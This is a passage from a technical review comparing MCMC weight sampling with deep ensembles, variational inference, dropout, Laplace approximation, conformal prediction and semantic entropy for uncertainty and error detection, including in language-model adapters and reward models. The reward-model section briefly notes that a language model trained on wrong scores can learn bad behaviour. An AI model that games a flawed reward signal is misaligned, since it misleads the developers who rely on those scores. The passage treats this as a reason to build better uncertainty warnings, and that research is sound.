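Sommer and colleagues say that sampling takes about twice as much computation as the ensemble in total. That fits the bike-sharing data, but the other totals range from 2.4 to 5 times. The improvement also varies, with sampling cutting the error by almost three-quarters on the energy data but by only 5% on the protein data. On the IMDB film reviews, where the networks had between 56,000 and 106,000 weights, MILE and the ensemble differed in accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

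These figures exclude the computation needed for prediction. MILE uses 100 or 1,000 networks from each chain, compared with one per ensemble member, so its predictions take 100 or 1,000 times as many forward passes. MILE also scales badly to large datasets. On the protein data, sampling time grew roughly with the square of the number of training examples, probably because of hardware memory limits.

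Batch gradients do not necessarily reduce the computation that sampling needs. Sommer and colleagues compared MILE with a batch version that makes the same number of passes through the data. On the airfoil data, the two had similar average log-likelihoods (0.67 and 0.63). When the batch version took only as many steps as MILE, and so made far fewer passes, its log-likelihood fell to 0.44.

### The cheaper methods and what they give up

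| Method | Training | Weights to store | Forward passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from one network | one run | one set | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | N runs | N sets | N |
| Variational inference | one run, with extra parameters | up to two sets | N |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one run | one set | N |
| Laplace approximation | one run, then a curvature estimate | one set and the curvature | 1, plus derivatives |
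| Sampling the last layer | one run and a small chain | one set and N last layers | 1, plus N last layers |
| MCMC over all weights | usually one run per chain, then the chain | N sets | N |

**Deep ensembles** are simple and can run in parallel. But training looks for weights with a low loss and does not visit regions of weight space in proportion to their posterior probability, so Samplawski and colleagues overstate the case when they write that an ensemble in principle samples the true posterior. An ensemble offers no control over how much each region counts, though pooled short chains have the same weakness.

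**Variational inference** finds the closest match to the posterior within a simple family of distributions, often a separate bell curve for each weight. It usually misses correlations between weights and covers only one region of the posterior. Wimmer describes the quality of the uncertainty from such approximations as questionable. Marszałek, Bałazy and colleagues say in *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence* (2025) that they also make adapters larger and harder to train. *C-LoRA* (2025) proposes limiting the extra parameters by putting a small r × r matrix between B and A and making only that matrix random. At rank 8, in a layer with 4,096 inputs, this gives 64 random entries, compared with 32,768 if all of A is random.

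**Monte Carlo dropout** keeps switching off random units during prediction, so each forward pass uses a slightly different network. How much the passes disagree depends heavily on the dropout rate, which Samplawski and colleagues set to 10%. The disagreement is also not guaranteed to shrink properly as data accumulate.

**The Laplace approximation** fits a bell curve around the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss to set its width. It misses any asymmetry in the posterior and regions away from those weights. A full covariance matrix for 4.2 million adapter weights would have almost 18 trillion entries, so users have to simplify it. In tests by Samplawski and colleagues, even a simplified version used far more memory than the other methods, especially for the larger models.

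**Sampling only the last layer** lets the user run the rest of the network just once for each input. With 4,096 features and four possible answers, each draw has 16,384 weights, a negligible addition to a network with billions. But all the draws use the same features, so if the earlier layers give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, both inputs get the same uncertainty score.

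**Some uncertainty scores require only one network.** The simplest is the maximum class probability. The energy score, −log Σ_k exp(f_k), also uses the overall level of the class scores f_k. Other scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. None of these methods compares different networks that fit the same data.

**Conformal prediction** gives a set of answers instead of one. A user who wants 95% coverage could take 999 held-out examples and compute one minus the probability that the network gave to each correct label. The 950th smallest of these values is the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every label whose value is at or below the threshold.

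The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning every ordering of the 999 examples and the new one is equally likely. The new example's value is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties), so the set contains the correct label with 95% probability, however bad the network is. But a poor network tends to produce sets with too many labels to be useful. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, contrasts this guarantee with Bayesian learning, which offers only "empirical reliability".

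The 95% is also an average over inputs, so coverage could be 98% on the easiest nine-tenths and 68% on the rest. If a digit classifier receives a letter, exchangeability fails and no set of digits contains the right answer. Conformal prediction can use the averaged probabilities from sampled networks as easily as those from one network, so a user can combine it with MCMC.

### Finding wrong answers

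A fair test would give every method the same total computation for training and prediction, then measure how well each one detects errors. Published comparisons of MCMC with other methods rarely do this.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger and colleagues criticised how researchers test failure detection. Four research fields were working on the problem, each with its own measures and baselines. Many studies tested only inputs from unknown classes, although networks also fail on familiar classes when conditions change. When the team tested methods from these fields together on image classifiers, maximum softmax probability performed best overall. The finding is several years old and is weak evidence about the newest samplers, but it is a good reason to include maximum softmax probability in any comparison.

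Some recent samplers have done better than deep ensembles. In 2026, Sommer and colleagues measured the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) for a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer with 22 million weights on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Cyclical SGLD is a version of SGLD that repeatedly raises and lowers its step size.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 area | Imagenette accuracy | Imagenette area |
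|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.0% | 1.61% | 76.9% | 6.45% |
| SGHMC | 91.0% | 1.27% | 75.8% | 7.58% |
| Cyclical SGLD | 91.4% | 1.11% | 76.4% | 6.91% |
| pSMILE | 91.4% | 1.13% | 77.3% | 5.89% |

All three samplers beat the ensemble on CIFAR-10, but only pSMILE did on Imagenette. Part of the improvement comes from making fewer errors. To measure the ranking separately, we can rescale each area so that 0 is a perfect ranking at that accuracy and 1 is a random one. The ensemble then gets about 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 on Imagenette, while pSMILE gets 0.09 and 0.16. So pSMILE also ranked its errors slightly better.

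The comparison does not show whether sampling was the best use of the computation. The chains start from trained networks, so sampling takes additional computation. Training more networks, or training them for longer, might have produced some of the same improvement.

### Finding unfamiliar inputs

Changing the uncertainty score can help as much as sampling hundreds of networks. Raina and Schmah also tried a score that measures the distance between a single network's raw outputs for an image and for a near neighbour among the training images. With 500 training digits, replacing entropy with this score raised the single network's average AUROC from 46.8% to 86.0%, about what 500 Bayesian neural networks achieved with the entropy of their average prediction.

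Sampling's advantage was greater with larger training sets. With 5,000 training digits, the single network with the distance score reached 92.2% and the 500 networks reached 95.6%. The 500 networks came from variational inference, so these results don't rule out a larger benefit from MCMC. However, specialised single-network detectors beat full-batch HMC on house numbers.

Results from photographs and digits may not carry over to noisier data. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods on brain signals people produce when they imagine moving a body part. They left one kind of movement out of training and checked whether the networks were more uncertain about it. Many of the methods were ineffective because the networks were already very uncertain about familiar signals. Monte Carlo dropout did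 best, and they recommend it along with deep ensembles. They did not test MCMC, but cite an earlier study by Chetkin, Shishkin and Kozyrskiy in which Bayesian methods including MCMC worked satisfactorily for only some people.

Mulder and colleagues also found that networks with higher accuracy on familiar movements were better at detecting unfamiliar ones. A user with limited computing resources should therefore probably try a better classifier and a better single-network score before running hundreds of forward passes. Sampling is easier to justify when training data are scarce, the network is small enough to sample properly, and a missed warning would have serious consequences.

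### Sampling the adapters of a language model

The largest language models with MCMC-sampled adapters in published work seem to have about 4 billion weights, probably far fewer than frontier models. Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) sampled LoRA adapters for two Qwen3 models in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning*. One model answered multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA, and the other answered yes-or-no questions about medical images from SLAKE.

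Batch gradients showed signs of rare but very large errors, which can disrupt an ordinary Langevin sampler. The RA-LMC sampler computes three batch gradients and takes their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all three. It then adds the difference between a fourth gradient and this median, shortening the difference if it is too large. This limits the effect of any one gradient with a very large error, but each update needs at least four batch gradients, whereas ordinary fine-tuning needs one.

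The table compares RA-LMC with simpler Langevin sampling and several other methods, including BLoB, a variational method. Lower values are better for both negative log-likelihood (NLL) and expected calibration error (ECE).

| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | NLL | ECE | SLAKE accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4% | 0.617 | 0.070 | 89.2% | 1.070 | 0.103 |
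| Temperature scaling | 91.4% | 0.293 | 0.031 | 89.2% | 0.278 | 0.036 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.3% | 0.545 | 0.066 | 89.4% | 0.832 | 0.098 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.6% | 0.459 | 0.058 | 90.0% | 0.660 | 0.084 |
| Laplace | 91.9% | 0.317 | 0.093 | 89.4% | 0.283 | 0.066 |
| BLoB | 90.8% | 0.299 | 0.028 | 88.9% | 0.242 | 0.021 |
| Simple Langevin sampling | 86.7% | 0.370 | 0.045 | 89.9% | 0.289 | 0.059 |
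| RA-LMC | 92.1% | 0.264 | 0.030 | 90.6% | 0.254 | 0.051 |

RA-LMC was the most accurate method on both tests, but it beat the deep ensemble by only about two questions on each. Its probabilities were much better than the ensemble's. Temperature scaling, which needs one extra number and one forward pass, achieved most of RA-LMC's improvement in NLL over ordinary fine-tuning, 92% on OpenBookQA and 97% on SLAKE.

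None of these measures shows how well a method detects wrong answers. On SLAKE, temperature scaling cut the NLL from 1.070 to 0.278 without improving error detection. It divides all the scores by the same number, which, with two possible answers, changes every confidence but does not change how the questions rank by confidence. RA-LMC's better NLL might likewise come mostly from less extreme probabilities. Sahin and colleagues also did not test unfamiliar inputs.

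It is also unclear how close the sampled adapters come to the posterior. For the language models, Sahin and colleagues replaced the step-size rule in their theorems with updates from AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the theorems don't cover these runs. Even where the theorems apply, their measure of convergence can be small when a chain samples separate regions in the wrong proportions.

Samplawski and colleagues did not test any MCMC method, but their benchmark helps show when uncertainty about an adapter matters. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on nested sets of everyday reasoning questions. Bayesian adapters had better uncertainty scores than ordinary ones when the training set was small, but the scores of all the methods converged as it grew. On medical images with heavy added noise, the entropy of wrong answers was high for most of the Bayesian methods but stayed low for ordinary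 fine-tuning. Temperature scaling was again competitive. For the image test, they reported only the average entropy of wrong answers, so the results don't show how many correct answers an entropy threshold would also have rejected.

Disagreement was more useful for choosing which examples to label. The models started with ten labelled examples and received ten more in each round. Most of the Bayesian methods used mutual information to select examples and ended up with better log-likelihoods than the single networks, which used entropy. Running extra forward passes to reduce the number of labels needed may be worthwhile if an expert has to provide them.

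So far, sampling all the weights of a language model has been possible only at a much smaller scale. Sommer and colleagues used pSMILE to sample a model with 10.8 million weights trained on Shakespeare. Over a wide range of initial step sizes, the sampled model predicted text better than the trained networks from which the chains started. The experiment tested next-word prediction but not detecting false statements made by the model.

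### Asking one model several times

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks each word at random from its predicted probabilities. Semantic entropy measures how much these answers vary in meaning, as a warning that they may be unreliable. As *OpenHalDet* (2026) describes the method, the user draws several answers and runs a second model to group those that mean the same thing, judged by whether each implies the other. The user then adds up the weights of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten equally weighted answers name Canberra as the capital of Australia and three name Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats, regardless of how the answers are worded.

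The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of answers generated, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) aims to estimate the entropy from as few as possible. The method needs no access to the weights and no fine-tuning. But the weights stay fixed, so if training has made a wrong answer very likely, the model may repeat it ten times.

Sampled adapters could reveal such an error if the fine-tuning data did not determine the answer. But they could also all make the same error, because they share the original network, which probably holds most of the model's factual knowledge. No published experiment seems to have tested whether MCMC-sampled adapters detect wrong answers better than repeated answers from one model. Such an experiment could easily match the computation used for prediction, because ten adapters answering once each generate as much text as one model answering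 ten times.

There also appears to be no published evidence on sampling weights or adapters in frontier-scale models. Results from smaller models may not hold at that scale, because measured disagreement can collapse as networks grow.

### Reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, usually so that developers can train the language model to get higher scores. If the scores are wrong, the language model can learn bad behaviour, so a warning that a score is unreliable would be valuable. *RewardUQ* (2026) covers several ways to produce such a warning. Developers can train several small output networks, or heads, on top of one shared language model, train several LoRA adapters, each with its own head, or apply dropout just before the last layer of a fine-tuned model. These are all ensemble or dropout methods, and there seems to be no published reward model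 with weights sampled by MCMC.

Sampling only the head would be a sensible place to start. A linear head on 4,096 features has about 4,000 weights, fewer than many networks that MILE has sampled, and the part of the model that takes the most compute would run only once per answer. The sampled heads could weigh an answer's features differently, but none could detect a flaw that the features don't capture.
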